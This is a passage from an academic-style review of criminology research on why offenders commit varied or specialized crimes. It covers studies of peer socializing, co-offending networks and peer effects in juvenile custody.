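Where the friends meet also matters. Hoeben and Bernasco (2026), in *Beyond the Borders of the Residential Neighborhood*, found that most unstructured socializing takes place outside the neighbourhood where a teenager lives. This socializing was more strongly related to delinquency in neighbourhoods with low collective efficacy, where residents have little trust in one another and are less willing to intervene. Osgood and colleagues had expected control to come mostly from people whose role obliges them to act, and thought passers-by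 were less likely to step in. The newer evidence suggests that ordinary residents can also restrain young people.

### Whether people inclined to offend choose to hang out

Selection could also explain all of these associations, if teenagers who find theft and drink tempting also prefer spending evenings with friends to doing homework. Within-person comparisons control for stable preferences, but they are less decisive if an inherited tendency or a family's influence changes in strength as children get older.

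Meldrum and Barnes (2017), in *Unstructured Socializing with Peers and Delinquent Behavior*, studied twins from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent to Adult Health, an American survey. The first wave had 1,200 respondents, with an average age of 15.6, and the second had 1,103. Identical twins share virtually all of their genes and fraternal twins share about half, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. Researchers can use this difference in genetic similarity to estimate how much genes and the shared home contribute to a behaviour.

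Suppose one identical twin spends many more evenings out than the other. If genes and upbringing entirely explained why sociable teenagers break the law, the twin who goes out more should be no more delinquent than the other. If that twin is more delinquent, the difference must come from something the twins do not share, possibly time with friends.

Meldrum and Barnes found that socializing was associated with delinquency even after they controlled for genes, the shared environment and a range of influences that differ between twins. The association held both when they compared the two at the same time and when they related earlier socializing to later delinquency. Their additional analyses, which specified the association in other ways, gave what they describe as qualified support.

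This finding is good evidence against the simplest selection argument, in which a family's genes and home life account for everything. It is weaker evidence that spending time with friends causes crime, because twins can differ in unmeasured ways. One twin may make rougher friends, or become more impulsive after an injury, and then go out more and also offend more. The finding also concerns delinquency in general, so it does not establish that time with friends explains why one person commits different kinds of crime.

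### Which activities go with which crimes

An opportunity theory should be able to say something about the kind of crime as well as the amount. Miller (2013), in *Individual Offending, Routine Activities, and Activity Settings*, looked for such links among at least 3,064 15-year-olds in Edinburgh. He grouped their leisure activities into five patterns and tested how each related to assault, fare evasion, shoplifting, vandalism and drug use. All five patterns were related to offending, but to different offences:

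- Hanging around locally with friends went with assault, shoplifting and vandalism.
- Nightlife went with assault and drug use.
- Youth clubs and sports went with assault and fare evasion.

Miller suggests that the patterns of offending differ partly because each setting has different targets and aids to crime. Passengers on a bus or train can avoid the fare, and local streets have shops and walls to target. Assault appears in all three patterns, perhaps because it requires little beyond another person.

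These results suggest how a teenager could build up a varied record. One who plays football, spends time on local streets and sometimes goes out at night would pass through settings associated with all five offences. One who did only one of these things would encounter settings associated with fewer of them. The study did not test this prediction, since it modelled each offence separately and did not measure the mix of offences in each teenager's record.

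The result for clubs and sports seems to conflict with the American survey, in which active sports were unrelated to crime. The samples differ in age, and 15-year-olds may depend on sport for much of their contact with other teenagers. Osgood and colleagues had warned that organized activities can indirectly increase unstructured socializing by widening people's circle of friends and taking them further from home. But Miller's data come from a single point in time, and he acknowledges that selection may have influenced the results. For example, teenagers who enjoy physical confrontation may choose both football and fighting.

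### How much variety arises without special places

Miller's explanation requires places to differ in the crimes they make possible. Brantingham (2016), in *Crime Diversity*, asked how much of the variety of crime could arise if places did not differ in this way. He borrowed a neutral model from ecology, where researchers use such models to predict how many species an area will contain. His version assumes that all environments are equivalent and that each type of crime occurs independently of the others.

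Under these assumptions, the chance that a type of crime occurs in an area depends only on the size of the area and how common that crime is in the city. If an area covers a fraction a of the city, each crime has a chance of 1 − a of falling outside it. All n crimes of one type fall outside with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so at least one falls inside with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities for all types gives the area's expected richness, meaning the expected number of different types of crime in it.

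If a city has 1,000 thefts, 100 robberies and 5 arsons, an area covering 1 per cent of it will almost certainly have a theft, and has a 63 per cent chance of a robbery and a 5 per cent chance of an arson. Its expected richness is therefore about 1.7 crime types. In an area covering 10 per cent, theft and robbery are almost certain and the chance of an arson is 41 per cent, so the expected richness is about 2.4. The larger area has more variety only because it contains more crimes.

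Brantingham compared the model with 172,055 crimes in Los Angeles in 2013. Richness increased with area broadly as the model predicted, and the predictions matched the data after he rescaled them by a constant. He estimated that non-random clustering or combinations of crimes accounted for at most 20 per cent of average richness. A modified model that allowed some places to have more crime than others also reproduced the variation in richness between areas of the same size.

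Very general laws about quantity can produce most of the variety in a set of crimes, so variety does not by itself show that something brought those crimes together. The same reasoning suggests a baseline for people. Someone whose 20 offences were drawn at random from a city's crimes would have a varied record even if no trait or setting favoured any particular combination. By that standard, versatility among frequent offenders is to be expected, and only specialization needs a special cause.

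The study does not show, however, that places have little influence on which crimes occur. Richness is the number of crime types at a place, regardless of their proportions. The shopping centre and the street of bars in the earlier example both have a richness of 2, although thefts dominate in one and assaults in the other. A neutral model could predict richness perfectly without predicting which crime dominates. The study also measured the variety of crimes at places, not the versatility of offenders, who may each have committed one kind of crime or many.

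### School days and days off

Stronger evidence that settings affect the mix of crimes comes from a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside people's control change their exposure to a setting. In *Are Idle Hands the Devil's Workshop?*, Jacob and Lefgren (2003) combined daily crime records with school calendars from 29 American jurisdictions to compare days when young people were in school with days when they were not.

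They compared school days with teacher in-service days, when teachers attend training or plan lessons and pupils have the day off. Weekends and summer holidays would have made a poor comparison, because violence rises at weekends and in hot weather for reasons unrelated to school. In-service days are scattered through the school year, so there is little reason for the weather or pupils' moods to differ systematically on them. Pupils' lasting traits are the same on both kinds of day, so they cannot explain a difference between the two.

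Jacob and Lefgren found that juvenile property crime was 14 per cent lower on school days, but juvenile violent crime was 28 per cent higher. They attribute the lower property crime to incapacitation, because supervised pupils have less chance to steal or damage things. They attribute the higher violent crime to concentration, because school brings many young people together and gives them more occasions for conflict. They found no sign that the results came from more complete reporting on school days or from young people shifting their crimes between days.

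On school days, property crime fell but violence rose, so settings cannot be ranked on a single scale from safe to criminogenic for all crimes. The 1996 version of the theory would not predict more violence in a setting full of authority figures. Supervision seems to have protected property better than it protected pupils from one another.

The mix of crimes changed much more than the amount. According to NBER's *Incapacitation, Concentration, and Juvenile Crime* (2003), a summary of the study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, one more school day would mean 0.29 fewer property crimes and 0.25 more violent crimes in a city of 120,000 people. Dividing these numbers by the percentage changes gives approximate daily totals for such a city:

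| | Day off | School day |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile property crimes | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Juvenile violent crimes | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| Total | 2.96 | 2.92 |
| Violent crimes as a share of the total | 30% | 39% |
| Diversity index for the city | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Total juvenile crime hardly changes, but the violent share rises by nine percentage points. A researcher who counted only the total would have concluded that school made no difference.

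None of this shows how versatile any young person was. Two towns could have identical police totals of ten thefts on days off and ten fights on school days. In the first, ten teenagers commit one theft each and ten others have one fight each, so every record has a diversity index of 0. In the second, ten teenagers each commit one theft and have one fight, so every record scores 0.5. Inferring individual behaviour from group totals is called the ecological fallacy, and here it would make the first town's specialists look versatile.

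Even if each young offender's crimes had the same mix as the city's, alternating between school days and days off would add little to versatility. With equal numbers of offences on each kind of day, the nine-point difference would raise the index of the combined record by only about 0.004. The experiment is convincing evidence that a setting can change the mix of crimes, but this change is far too small to explain the versatility of frequent offenders.

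### Short-term changes in individual records

McGloin and colleagues addressed the question more directly because they measured the mix of crimes in individual records. They found that both propensity and life circumstances, including employment, marriage, and drug and alcohol use, affected short-term versatility.

Routine activity theory explains why these circumstances might matter. A job fills the day and may put someone in charge of money or goods. Married people tend to spend more evenings at home and fewer with friends, so marriage should remove some opportunities and narrow the range of crimes, as it did among the Dutch offenders described earlier. Regular drug use could widen the range because it brings people into contact with dealers and creates a need for cash. Friends who commit one particular crime may complicate the pattern by steering each other towards it.

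But these circumstances do not measure opportunity alone. A spouse may disapprove of crime as well as take up a person's evenings. Alcohol is a clearer example, because it brings people to bars where fights start and also weakens their ability to resist temptation. If someone's crimes become more varied during a period of heavy drinking, part of the change may come from a temporary loss of self-control. A finding that drinking affects versatility would therefore support both explanations, and only separate measures of where people drank and how impulsively they behaved could show how much each contributes.

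Propensity affects the mix of crimes a person commits, which it would not do if it simply multiplied the number of opportunities. One possible reason is that crimes differ in how much inclination they require. Many people might keep a wallet they found, but far fewer would threaten its owner with a knife. If so, someone with a high propensity would commit both crimes in a setting where most people would commit only the first.

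## Friends, accomplices and the range of crimes

Friends can influence a person's crimes in three ways that are easy to confuse. A teenager may have friends who break the law, spend time with them, or commit crimes with them, and the first two can happen without the third. Only the third is co-offending, which means committing a crime with at least one other person. That person need not be a friend, as when a burglar works with someone he met that afternoon.

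Each kind of contact could widen or narrow the range of crimes a person commits:

- Friends who break the law may pass on attitudes and know-how. Theories of social learning expect these lessons to be specific, so that a friend who uses marijuana makes marijuana use more likely but not violence. Friends who only steal should therefore narrow a person's crimes to theft, and friends with varied habits should widen them.
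- Time with friends changes the situation a person is in. Unstructured socializing makes many crimes easier at once, which should widen the range, but an afternoon with friends who shoplift offers mainly chances to shoplift.
- An accomplice can supply what a particular crime needs, such as a car, a lookout or a buyer for stolen goods. Several accomplices with different contacts could open up several kinds of crime, while one regular partner may turn a single kind into a routine.

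### Whether friends share a speciality

Young people with delinquent friends commit more crime than others, and criminologists often cite this as evidence that friends influence one another. But most studies of this link add many kinds of delinquency into one total, so they measure only how much young people offend. The criminologist Mark Warr objected in 2002 that such a correlation can appear even when friends commit entirely different offences. A boy who gets into fights and whose friends shoplift would count as a case of peer influence, even though he does not copy their offences.

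Thomas (2015), in *Delinquent Peer Influence on Offending Versatility*, responded to this objection by asking whether friends resemble each other in the kind of crime they favour. He used two American samples, one of 1,390 adolescents from the evaluation of a gang prevention programme and one of 1,848 from the national survey that also supplied the twins described earlier. His statistical model separates how much a person offends from how strongly they lean towards one type of offence.

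Adolescents whose friends specialized in violence, theft or substance use were more likely to specialize in the same thing. A single general trait does not easily explain this. If impulsive teenagers simply befriended one another, friends would have similar amounts of delinquency, but there would be no reason for them to favour the same kind.

The PROSPER Peers Project surveyed 11,183 American adolescents aged 10 to 17 in up to five waves about their own behaviour, their friends and the unstructured time they spent with each friend. Researchers then compared each adolescent's answers across waves. When adolescents spent more unstructured time with friends who stole, they were more likely to steal, and theft made up a larger share of the kinds of misbehaviour they reported. The same was true of vandalism, violence, and the use of alcohol, cigarettes and drugs.

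To measure specialization in theft, the researchers divided the number of types of theft a person reported by the total number of types of delinquency they reported. A teenager who reported two types of theft and one type of vandalism scored 0.67 for theft and 0.33 for vandalism. The score doesn't depend on how often each act occurred, so it would be the same if the teenager had stolen fifty times and vandalized something once.

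A teenager who spends the autumn with friends who drink and the spring with friends who shoplift may lean towards drinking first and shoplifting later. This would fit the short-term specialization in the records of serious offenders. The friends' influence, like that of unstructured socializing in general, could come from the opportunities they provide or from a change in the teenager's attitudes.

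Thomas (2016), in *On the Relationship Between Peer Isolation and Offending Specialization*, found that young people in the American National Youth Survey who were isolated from their peers specialized more than those who were not. The diversity of young people's offending also changed after they became isolated or stopped being isolated. If friends can narrow a person's range of crimes, isolation might have been expected to reduce specialization instead.

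The two results are compatible if most young people have friends with different habits. One friend who steals and another who fights could together widen a person's range, although each encourages only one kind of crime. Someone with no friends would miss both influences. However, isolated youths would also look more specialized if they merely committed fewer offences.

### Specialized groups and versatile members

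Co-offending groups can specialize even when the people in them do not. In 1996 Warr used the 1967 National Surveys of Youth to study delinquent groups in the United States. *On the Relationship between Co-Offending Network Redundancy and Offending Versatility* (McGloin and Piquero, 2010) reports his finding that offenders rarely committed different types of offence with the same group. Those with varied records usually moved between several fairly specialized groups.

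In 1931, the sociologist Clifford Shaw described a delinquent he called Sidney, who belonged to several distinct groups of offenders over the years. The type and seriousness of Sidney's crimes changed to match those of the group he was with. McGloin and Piquero cite him as an example of how a series of specialized groups can add up to a varied criminal career. One case cannot show how common this is, but it does record the order of events, which arrest totals omit.

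Moving between groups raises the diversity index just as moving between settings does. Someone who commits four car thefts with one group, four robberies with a second and four acts of vandalism with a third scores 0.67, although the index within each group is 0.

Group crimes as a whole could be varied even if many groups specialize, each in a different type of crime. Andresen and Felson (2012), in *Co-Offending and the Diversification of Crime Types*, compared crimes committed alone and with others at each year of age from 12 to 29, using largely metropolitan data from British Columbia for 2002 to 2006. The mix of co-offences was significantly more varied than that of solo offences. It favoured property crimes among young offenders, and the difference faded with age.

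Andresen and Felson measured the variety of crimes in a population, not the versatility of individual offenders. Their result suggests that having accomplices makes more kinds of crime feasible for young people, but it cannot show that any one young person commits more kinds.

### Accomplice networks in Philadelphia

McGloin and Piquero compared the versatility of each person's offending record with the structure of their network of accomplices. They drew on economic sociology. Ronald Burt, developing work by Mark Granovetter, had argued that people gain more from contacts who do not know each other, because contacts in the same circle tend to pass on the same news and openings. McGloin and Piquero therefore expected young offenders whose accomplices did not know each other to encounter a wider range of skills and criminal opportunities, and so to commit a wider range of crimes.

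One study used court records to trace the offending, from age 10 to 17, of juveniles arrested in Philadelphia in 1987. It focused on the 218 who had committed at least two crimes with others. On average, they had 6.5 arrests, including 4.2 for group crimes, and had offended with 7.5 different people. Only five had committed all their group crimes with the same partner.

McGloin and Piquero measured how closely connected a network was by its density, the share of all possible pairs in the network who have offended together. The young person at the centre counts as a member. If Sam, the young person at the centre, commits one crime with Lee and another with Joe, two of the three possible pairs have offended together, so the density is 0.67. If Lee and Joe also commit a crime together, even without Sam, the density rises to 1. If Sam instead has six accomplices who never offend with one another,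 6 of the 21 possible pairs have offended together, and the density is 0.29.

They then calculated two diversity indices for each person, one for group crimes and one for all crimes. Both measure the mix of violent, property and drug crimes, not the number of crimes. The average was 0.29 for group crimes and 0.35 for all crimes, out of a possible 0.67.

| | Group crimes | All crimes, including solo ones |
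|---|---|---|
| Correlation between density and the diversity index | −0.159 | −0.083 |
| Coefficient for density, allowing for number of accomplices | −0.280 | −0.101 |
| Standard error of that coefficient | 0.110 | 0.083 |
| Statistically significant | Yes | No |

Young people with denser networks committed a narrower range of group crimes. The number of accomplices made no difference to this range once density was in the model, which fits the idea that additional accomplices from the same circle add little to what the first already offers. But density explained only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in group versatility (a correlation of −0.159).

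Short records could have produced a similar result. People with few group crimes tend to have dense networks, because they have had fewer occasions to add separate accomplices, and they also tend to have a low diversity index. McGloin and Piquero report a correlation of −0.62 between density and the number of group crimes. They therefore repeated the analysis with controls for the number of offences and the age at first arrest, and the coefficient for density in group crimes was no smaller. Simpler measures of specialization, such as whether all of a person's crimes fell into one category, gave substantively the same results.

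### Why the null result for all crimes matters

The lack of a clear relationship with overall offending helps separate three explanations. The first is that low self-control produces both the networks and the versatility. Gottfredson and Hirschi held that people with little self-control find it hard to keep lasting relationships, so they should move from one accomplice to the next while committing whatever crimes they have the opportunity to commit. They would also lack self-control when alone, so their solo crimes should be varied too, and network density should predict the variety of all their crimes as well as it predicts the variety of their group crimes.

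The null result also weakens the idea that accomplices teach lasting skills. If Sam learns from Lee how to steal a car and from Joe how to sell drugs, he should be able to commit at least some of these crimes alone. A relationship confined to group crimes fits better with a third explanation, that accomplices make certain crimes possible or attractive while they are present. McGloin and Piquero suggest this explanation, and also that a person's wider circle of friends may shape the rest of their offending.

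The null result, a coefficient of −0.101 in a sample of 218, is compatible with true values from about −0.26 to 0.06, so it does not rule out an effect nearly as large as the estimate for group crimes. It is still a problem for explanations of overall versatility based on accomplice networks. Group crimes made up about two thirds of the average person's arrests, and including the remaining third was enough to leave no clear association.

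Violence shows a similar division between group and solo crime. In the supplementary results for *Co-offending and the Persistence of Violence* (Meneghini and Calderoni, 2024), 10.4 per cent of observations with co-offending in one year were followed by violence in the next, compared with 7.0 per cent of those with solo offending. Violence committed with others accounted for the whole difference (8.9 against 4.9 per cent). Violence committed alone was less common after co-offending (1.4 per cent) than after solo offending (2.1 per cent). These are raw rates for one type of crime, so they do not measure versatility or adjust for differences between the people involved.

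How loosely connected contacts help people is unclear even in legitimate work. McGloin and Piquero describe research in which television station managers with such networks tended to have better job mobility. Neither the amount of information managers got from their contacts nor the number of job offers explained this advantage. The Philadelphia records do not include what accomplices told or offered each other, so they cannot show whether variety in offending came from new information, new skills or just different company.

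### Groups that offended again in Bogotá

Warr's finding concerned American teenagers in the 1960s. Nieto, Davies and Borrion (2024), in *Exploring criminal specialisation in co-offending groups*, tested whether groups of adults also specialize. They used records from Colombia's Attorney General's Office on 76,697 people in Bogotá whom prosecutors linked to 35,604 investigations between 2010 and 2018. They defined a group as people who had all taken part in the same crime or crimes, whether or not those people belonged to a gang or saw themselves as a group.

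Of 29,195 groups, only 1,796, or about 6 per cent, were linked to a second investigation. Of these, 54 per cent had a diversity index of 0, meaning that all their crimes were of one type, although the classification had 17 types. Property crimes made up about 60 per cent of these specialized groups' crimes, but only 25 per cent of the others'.

A group with a short record can easily have an index of 0, which indicates complete specialization, and 1,555 of the 1,796 groups had only two investigations. For most groups, then, complete specialization meant committing the same type of crime twice. Two crimes drawn at random from the city's overall mix would be of the same type a little under a quarter of the time. A perfect match is even less likely when investigations cover several types of crime.

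Nieto and colleagues simulated groups that had no speciality. They kept each group's number of investigations and the number of crime types in each investigation, but drew the types at random, weighted by how common each was in the city. In 1,000 simulations, the share of completely specialized groups never exceeded 18 per cent. The real share was three times as high, so short records alone cannot explain it.

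If Warr's account applies to Bogotá, the members of these groups should build varied individual records by moving between specialized groups. Only 14 per cent of the people in groups that offended again belonged to more than one such group. This figure probably understates how often people changed partners, because it excludes groups that appeared only once. Nieto and colleagues did not calculate whether the people who moved between groups were more versatile.

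The specialized groups were active for shorter periods, with a median of 194 days between their first and last recorded crimes, compared with 402 for the other groups. Nieto and colleagues suggest that groups may specialize for short periods at a time, as individuals seem to. If so, some groups that look specialized would look versatile over a longer period, and their members could acquire a varied record without changing partners.

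### Accomplices with different experience in Sydney

A network built up over eight years does not show whether people changed their crimes after meeting new accomplices. A newer method, the relational hyperevent model, treats each crime as one event involving everyone who took part, instead of splitting a group of four into six pairs. Given who took part, it estimates how their earlier crimes and accomplices affect the odds that they committed one kind of crime rather than another.

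In *Offence versatility among co-offenders*, Bright, Lerner and colleagues (2024) analysed 333,326 crime events police recorded in Sydney between 2011 and 2015. They sorted the crimes into violence, property crime, market crime such as drug trafficking, and a large remaining category that included breaches of bail. Group events involved more than one category more often than solo events did, and Bright and colleagues conclude that co-offenders are more versatile than solo offenders.

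That conclusion needs qualifying, because variety within one event differs from variety over a career. If two men rob a shop and one of them assaults the owner, the police may record both property crime and violence for both men. Bright and colleagues also found that people acting with others were more likely than solo offenders to combine several kinds of crime in one event, but then more likely to repeat the same kinds.

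The most informative results concern pairs in which one person had committed a certain kind of crime before and the other had not. The table uses the published coefficients to compare these pairs with pairs in which neither person had committed it. It includes the additional effect of familiarity in group events, which Bright and colleagues leave out of their worked example.

| Who had committed this kind of crime before | Odds of market crime | Odds of property crime | Odds of violence |
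|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of the two | 24 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Both | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Market crime stands out because mixed pairs were more likely to commit it than pairs in which both had done so before. This fits the idea that experienced offenders bring in newcomers, who may have no other way to reach the suppliers and customers needed to sell drugs. The pattern may also reflect a division of labour, in which an established dealer uses people with clean records as couriers. In that case newcomers would add a new kind of offence to their records without learning much.

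Pairs in which both people had a violent record were much more likely to be violent than mixed pairs, in which only one did. This seems to conflict with a 2002 study by Kevin Conway and Joan McCord, which used the same Philadelphia data that McGloin and Piquero later analysed. It found that non-violent offenders who committed a crime with a violent accomplice were likely to turn to violence. Bright and colleagues point out that the Philadelphia offenders were much younger and that Conway and McCord examined only the effect of a person's first co-offence. The two studies also measured different outcomes. A mixed pair may rarely commit violence together, even if the member without a violent record becomes violent later.

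Bright and colleagues found that past accomplices' experience of a type of crime predicted whether a person would commit it next, even if that person had never done so before. For someone acting alone, having one past accomplice with experience of a category raised the odds of choosing it by about 25 per cent. This is evidence that influence can outlast the partnership, which the Philadelphia null result gave reason to doubt. However, the finding concerns which crime a person commits next, not how varied their whole record becomes.

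The 25 per cent figure is provisional for two reasons. The model counts every crime the accomplice had committed by then, including those committed after the two had worked together, which the person could not have learned from that partnership. It also assumes that a second experienced accomplice adds as much as the first. *Beyond Linearity and Time-Homogeneity* (2025) calls this assumption of linear effects a fundamental limitation of current hyperevent models.

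*Examining co-offending and re-offending across crime categories using relational hyperevent models* (Bright, Lerner and Putra Sadewo, 2025) found that people who had committed crimes with others were more versatile in their later offending. Market crime was again different. People who had committed it tended to continue with it and not take up new types of crime, while people with other kinds of record tended to stay out of it. Together with the result for mixed pairs, this suggests that few people enter market crime, that those who do often have an experienced partner, and that they specialize afterwards. If so, accomplices would widen a person's range of crimes when that person enters market crime and narrow it later.

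How much of offenders' versatility accomplices can explain depends partly on how common co-offending is. Only 3.3 per cent of the Sydney events involved more than one known offender. The true share is higher because police miss some accomplices, and co-offending is far more common among teenagers than adults. But where people commit nearly all recorded crimes alone, accomplices can explain most versatility only if they also influence the crimes people commit without them.

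### Whether similar offenders choose each other

Friends and accomplices may resemble each other through selection, because they chose each other. In the general version of this objection, impulsive people end up together and would have offended anyway. That can explain why delinquents have delinquent friends, but not why they share a speciality. In the more specific version, people who like fighting seek out others who like fighting. This can explain a shared speciality without any influence between friends, but it requires giving up the idea that one general trait lies behind all crime.

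Thomas's 2015 comparison of adolescents with their friends rules out the possibility Warr raised, that friends have nothing in common except the amount of their delinquency. But it cannot show whether a boy steals because his friends do or found his friends by stealing.

The PROSPER results and the finding that diversity changed when isolation did are better evidence, because they come from comparing the same people at different times, so stable tastes can't explain them. New tastes still could. If a teenager becomes interested in alcohol at 14 and then looks for friends who share that interest, his drinking and his time with drinkers will rise together even if his friends have no effect on him.

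The Philadelphia study is weaker on this point. McGloin and Piquero built both the networks and the diversity indices from the same eight years, so they could not tell which came first, and they thought each probably affected the other. They also took seriously a theory by the psychologist Terrie Moffitt, who distinguishes a small number of persistent offenders from the many people who offend only in adolescence. In her theory, persistent offenders have varied records for reasons of their own and attract a changing set of teenage followers, so their networks would be loosely connected even if accomplices had no effect on their crimes.

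McGloin and Piquero allowed for this theory and for low self-control by using age at first arrest and number of offences in place of direct measures. The number of offences is a poor substitute for propensity, since it also rises with opportunity. The null result is a better argument against both theories, because neither explains why versatility would depend on accomplices only in group crimes.

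The Bogotá simulations rule out chance, but not selection, as an explanation for specialization within groups. Nieto and colleagues compared real groups with groups whose crimes were drawn at random from the whole city. The relevant comparison is with the crimes that members committed on other occasions. Suppose two men each commit burglary 80 per cent of the time and theft otherwise. If they team up without influencing each other, and each joint crime follows the same odds, their first two crimes together will be of the same type 68 per cent of the time. In Bogotá, 64 per cent of two-person groups were completely specialized, a figure that moderately specialized individuals could produce even if the partnership had no effect on them.

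In 2017, Thomas Grund and Carlo Morselli used arrest data from Quebec to compare how specialized pairs of accomplices were with how specialized their members were individually. Nieto and colleagues report that 47 per cent of the more than ten thousand pairs in that study kept to a single type of crime. But the pairs were no more specialized than would be expected from their members' individual records, and possibly less. This is the most direct evidence that offenders select accomplices by type of crime, and it undermines the inference that specialized groups make their members specialize. It doesn't show how the members came to specialize, which could have happened among earlier friends or accomplices.

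Offenders do not necessarily choose their accomplices deliberately. McGloin and Piquero cite research on young offenders in Stockholm by Tove Pettersson, who thought that they mostly offended with people they met in daily life and did not search for suitable partners. This makes it less likely that offenders pick accomplices for their specialities. It also suggests that accomplices may commit similar crimes because they spend time in the same places. Two people who spend their evenings outside the same shops may both steal from them without influencing each other. An opportunity theorist can accept that explanation, although it attributes the thefts to the place rather than to the influence of companions.

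Knowing the order of events helps with some of these problems. The offenders in Conway and McCord's study were not violent before they worked with a violent accomplice, so their own violence could not have been the reason for the partnership. But someone who is already becoming more aggressive may also be more willing to work with violent people. The hyperevent models have the same weakness, because they adjust for the crimes a person has already committed but not for unrecorded interests or for places that past accomplices have in common.

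The most convincing test would be to assign companions at random and record the kinds of crime each person went on to commit. Researchers cannot assign companions to burglars, but custody comes closer to random assignment because people there have little say in who they live with.

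## What offenders learn from each other in custody

A young burglar who spends six months in custody with other burglars may come out more likely to burgle, or more willing to break the law in general. In the first case, custody has strengthened a separate habit, limited to one kind of crime. In the second, it has created a general disposition, which makes many kinds of crime more likely. The same surroundings could cause either change, so evidence that they influence offending is not by itself evidence against an underlying general disposition.

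The two changes affect the mix of crimes differently. Suppose someone averages two burglaries, one assault and one drug sale a year, which gives a diversity index of 0.625. If custody doubles his burglaries and changes nothing else, he will commit six offences a year and his index will fall to 0.5. If custody instead raises the rate of each crime by half, he will also commit six offences a year, but his index will stay at 0.625.

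Several criminal habits learned at the same time can look like a general disposition to offend. If a prisoner learns about burglary from one inmate, fighting from another and drug dealing from a third, his rates of all three offences may rise by half. A general disposition should also make him more likely to commit crimes that nobody around him practised, whereas separate habits should not.

### Why custody allows a test

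The philosopher Jeremy Bentham warned in 1830 that mixing prisoners indiscriminately could turn prisons into "schools of crime" (Johnsen and Khoury, 2024, *Peer Effects in Prison*). If inmates learn new types of crime there, they should leave more versatile than they arrived.

Inmates do not choose their company, but officials place them partly on the basis of past offences, so comparing one facility with another would be misleading. However, each facility's population keeps changing as sentences begin and end. Two burglars who serve time in the same place several months apart will live with different people, mainly because of the dates of everyone's sentences.

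Studies of peer influence in custody cannot explain why people start offending, because nearly everyone there has already offended. Facility records also show who was present at the same time but not who talked to whom, so researchers average the influence of close friends with that of people who barely spoke.

### Burglars among burglars in Florida

Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen (2007), in *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, applied this approach to 8,216 people who were 17 or younger when they left one of 169 juvenile facilities in Florida between July 1997 and June 1999. The facilities ranged from day programmes, whose participants lived at home, to halfway houses, boot camps and jails. The researchers checked whether each person faced a new charge within a year in any of ten categories of crime.

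They calculated the share of each person's peers with a record in each crime category, weighting each peer by the number of days the two overlapped. Someone who spent 60 days alongside a peer with a burglary record and 40 days alongside a peer without one would have a burglary exposure of 60 per cent.

For each crime, the researchers then estimated the effect of this exposure separately for people who already had a record of it and people who did not. Their model has a separate baseline for each of these groups in each facility (facility-by-prior-offence fixed effects). It therefore compares young burglars only with other young burglars who passed through the same facility at a different time, which removes lasting differences between facilities.

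The method works only if the timing of a person's arrival is unrelated to the kind of people already there. To check this, Bayer and colleagues used each person's record, age and background to predict their risk of new charges, then tested whether that risk was related to their peers' records. Without the facility baselines, the relationship was strong. With them, it almost vanished: for people with a record of felony drug crime, the coefficient fell from 0.522 to 0.002. (American law divides crimes into felonies, which are serious, and misdemeanours, which are less so.)

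Gang members arriving together could also have produced what looked like peer influence. But among people who left the same facility within a week of each other, 2.8 per cent came from the same postal area, compared with 2.7 per cent of everyone who left that facility.

The table shows how much the chance of a new charge changed when the share of peers with a record of the same crime rose by ten percentage points. The last column gives the level of statistical significance for people who already had a record of the crime.

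| Crime | Change for people with a record of it (percentage points) | Change for people without one (percentage points) | Significance for people with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felony sex offences | +3.4 | +0.4 | 5% level |
| Felony drug crime | +3.1 | +0.8 | 10% level only |
| Aggravated assault | +2.6 | +0.9 | 10% level only |
| Misdemeanour drug crime | +2.5 | −0.5 | 5% level |
| Burglary | +1.9 | −0.2 | 5% level |
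| Petty larceny, such as shoplifting | +1.0 | −1.1 | 10% level only |
| Robbery | +0.8 | −0.8 | Not significant |
| Car theft | −0.3 | +0.3 | Not significant |
| Grand larceny | −0.3 | 0.0 | Not significant |
| Felony weapons offences | −1.2 | +0.5 | Not significant |

Bayer and colleagues count the first six crimes as showing peer effects, although only three of them meet the usual 5 per cent standard. Taken together, the results are stronger evidence than most of them are alone, because if peers had no effect on people with a record of any of these crimes, results this far from zero would arise less than one time in a thousand.

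The researchers illustrate the size of the effects with a rise in exposure of one standard deviation, a common measure of a typical difference. For burglary, this is 16 percentage points, and it raises an experienced burglar's chance of a new burglary charge from 13.6 to 16.6 per cent. For felony drug crime, it is 10 points, and it raises the corresponding chance from 28.5 to 31.6 per cent. But these standard deviations include differences between facilities, which the method excludes. Within a facility, exposure varies only about half as much, so a typical difference adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a new charge for either crime.

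The true effects may be somewhat larger. The researchers had no data on peers who left before or after the study period, so they had to estimate part of many people's exposure. When they limited the analysis to people released in the middle two thirds of the period, the average effect across the ten crimes rose from 0.111 to 0.176, or from about 1.1 to 1.8 points for each ten-point rise in exposure.

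### Why reinforcement favours specialization

Peers mainly led offenders to commit more of the crimes they had already committed, which researchers call a reinforcing effect. A burglar influenced in this way commits more burglaries but no more assaults or drug sales, so burglary takes up a larger share of his record. Peers would have to introduce him to crimes he had not tried to make him more versatile, and Bayer and colleagues found no significant evidence of that for any of the ten crimes.

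That null result is fairly precise. Averaged across all ten crimes, the effect on people without a record was 0.006, compatible with true values from about −0.03 to 0.04. But it doesn't rule out the possibility that custody raises everyone's risk by the same proportion. People with no record of burglary start from a much lower risk of committing one. In the researchers' basic regression, someone with no record of any of the ten crimes had a 4.3 per cent chance of a new burglary charge, compared with 13.6 per cent for someone whose only record was for burglary. A proportional increase that added three percentage points for the person with a burglary record would add only about one for the other. Across all ten crimes, an effect a third as large for people without a record would still fall within the uncertainty.

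The evidence on which peers had an effect strengthens the case for separate habits. If custody spread a general willingness to offend, living with burglars should also have led to more thefts, assaults and drug crimes. The full results contain 90 such cross-effects, each linking peers' records of one crime to new charges for another. Only three were significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the four or five expected by chance.

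Reinforcement would not turn most of these young people into pure specialists, because they were already versatile when they arrived. They had records in an average of about 2.7 of the ten crime categories (the sum of the shares with a record in each). The right mix of peers could lead someone who had already burgled, shoplifted and used drugs to do more of all three without taking up any new type of crime.

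The offenders also showed some specialization before peer influence was taken into account. A burglary record raised the chance of a new burglary charge by 9.3 percentage points, while a record of one of the other nine crimes raised it by an average of only 1.4 points. Bayer and colleagues measured whether each kind of crime recurred, not how varied each person's later crimes were, so their results predict specialization but they did not observe it in later records.

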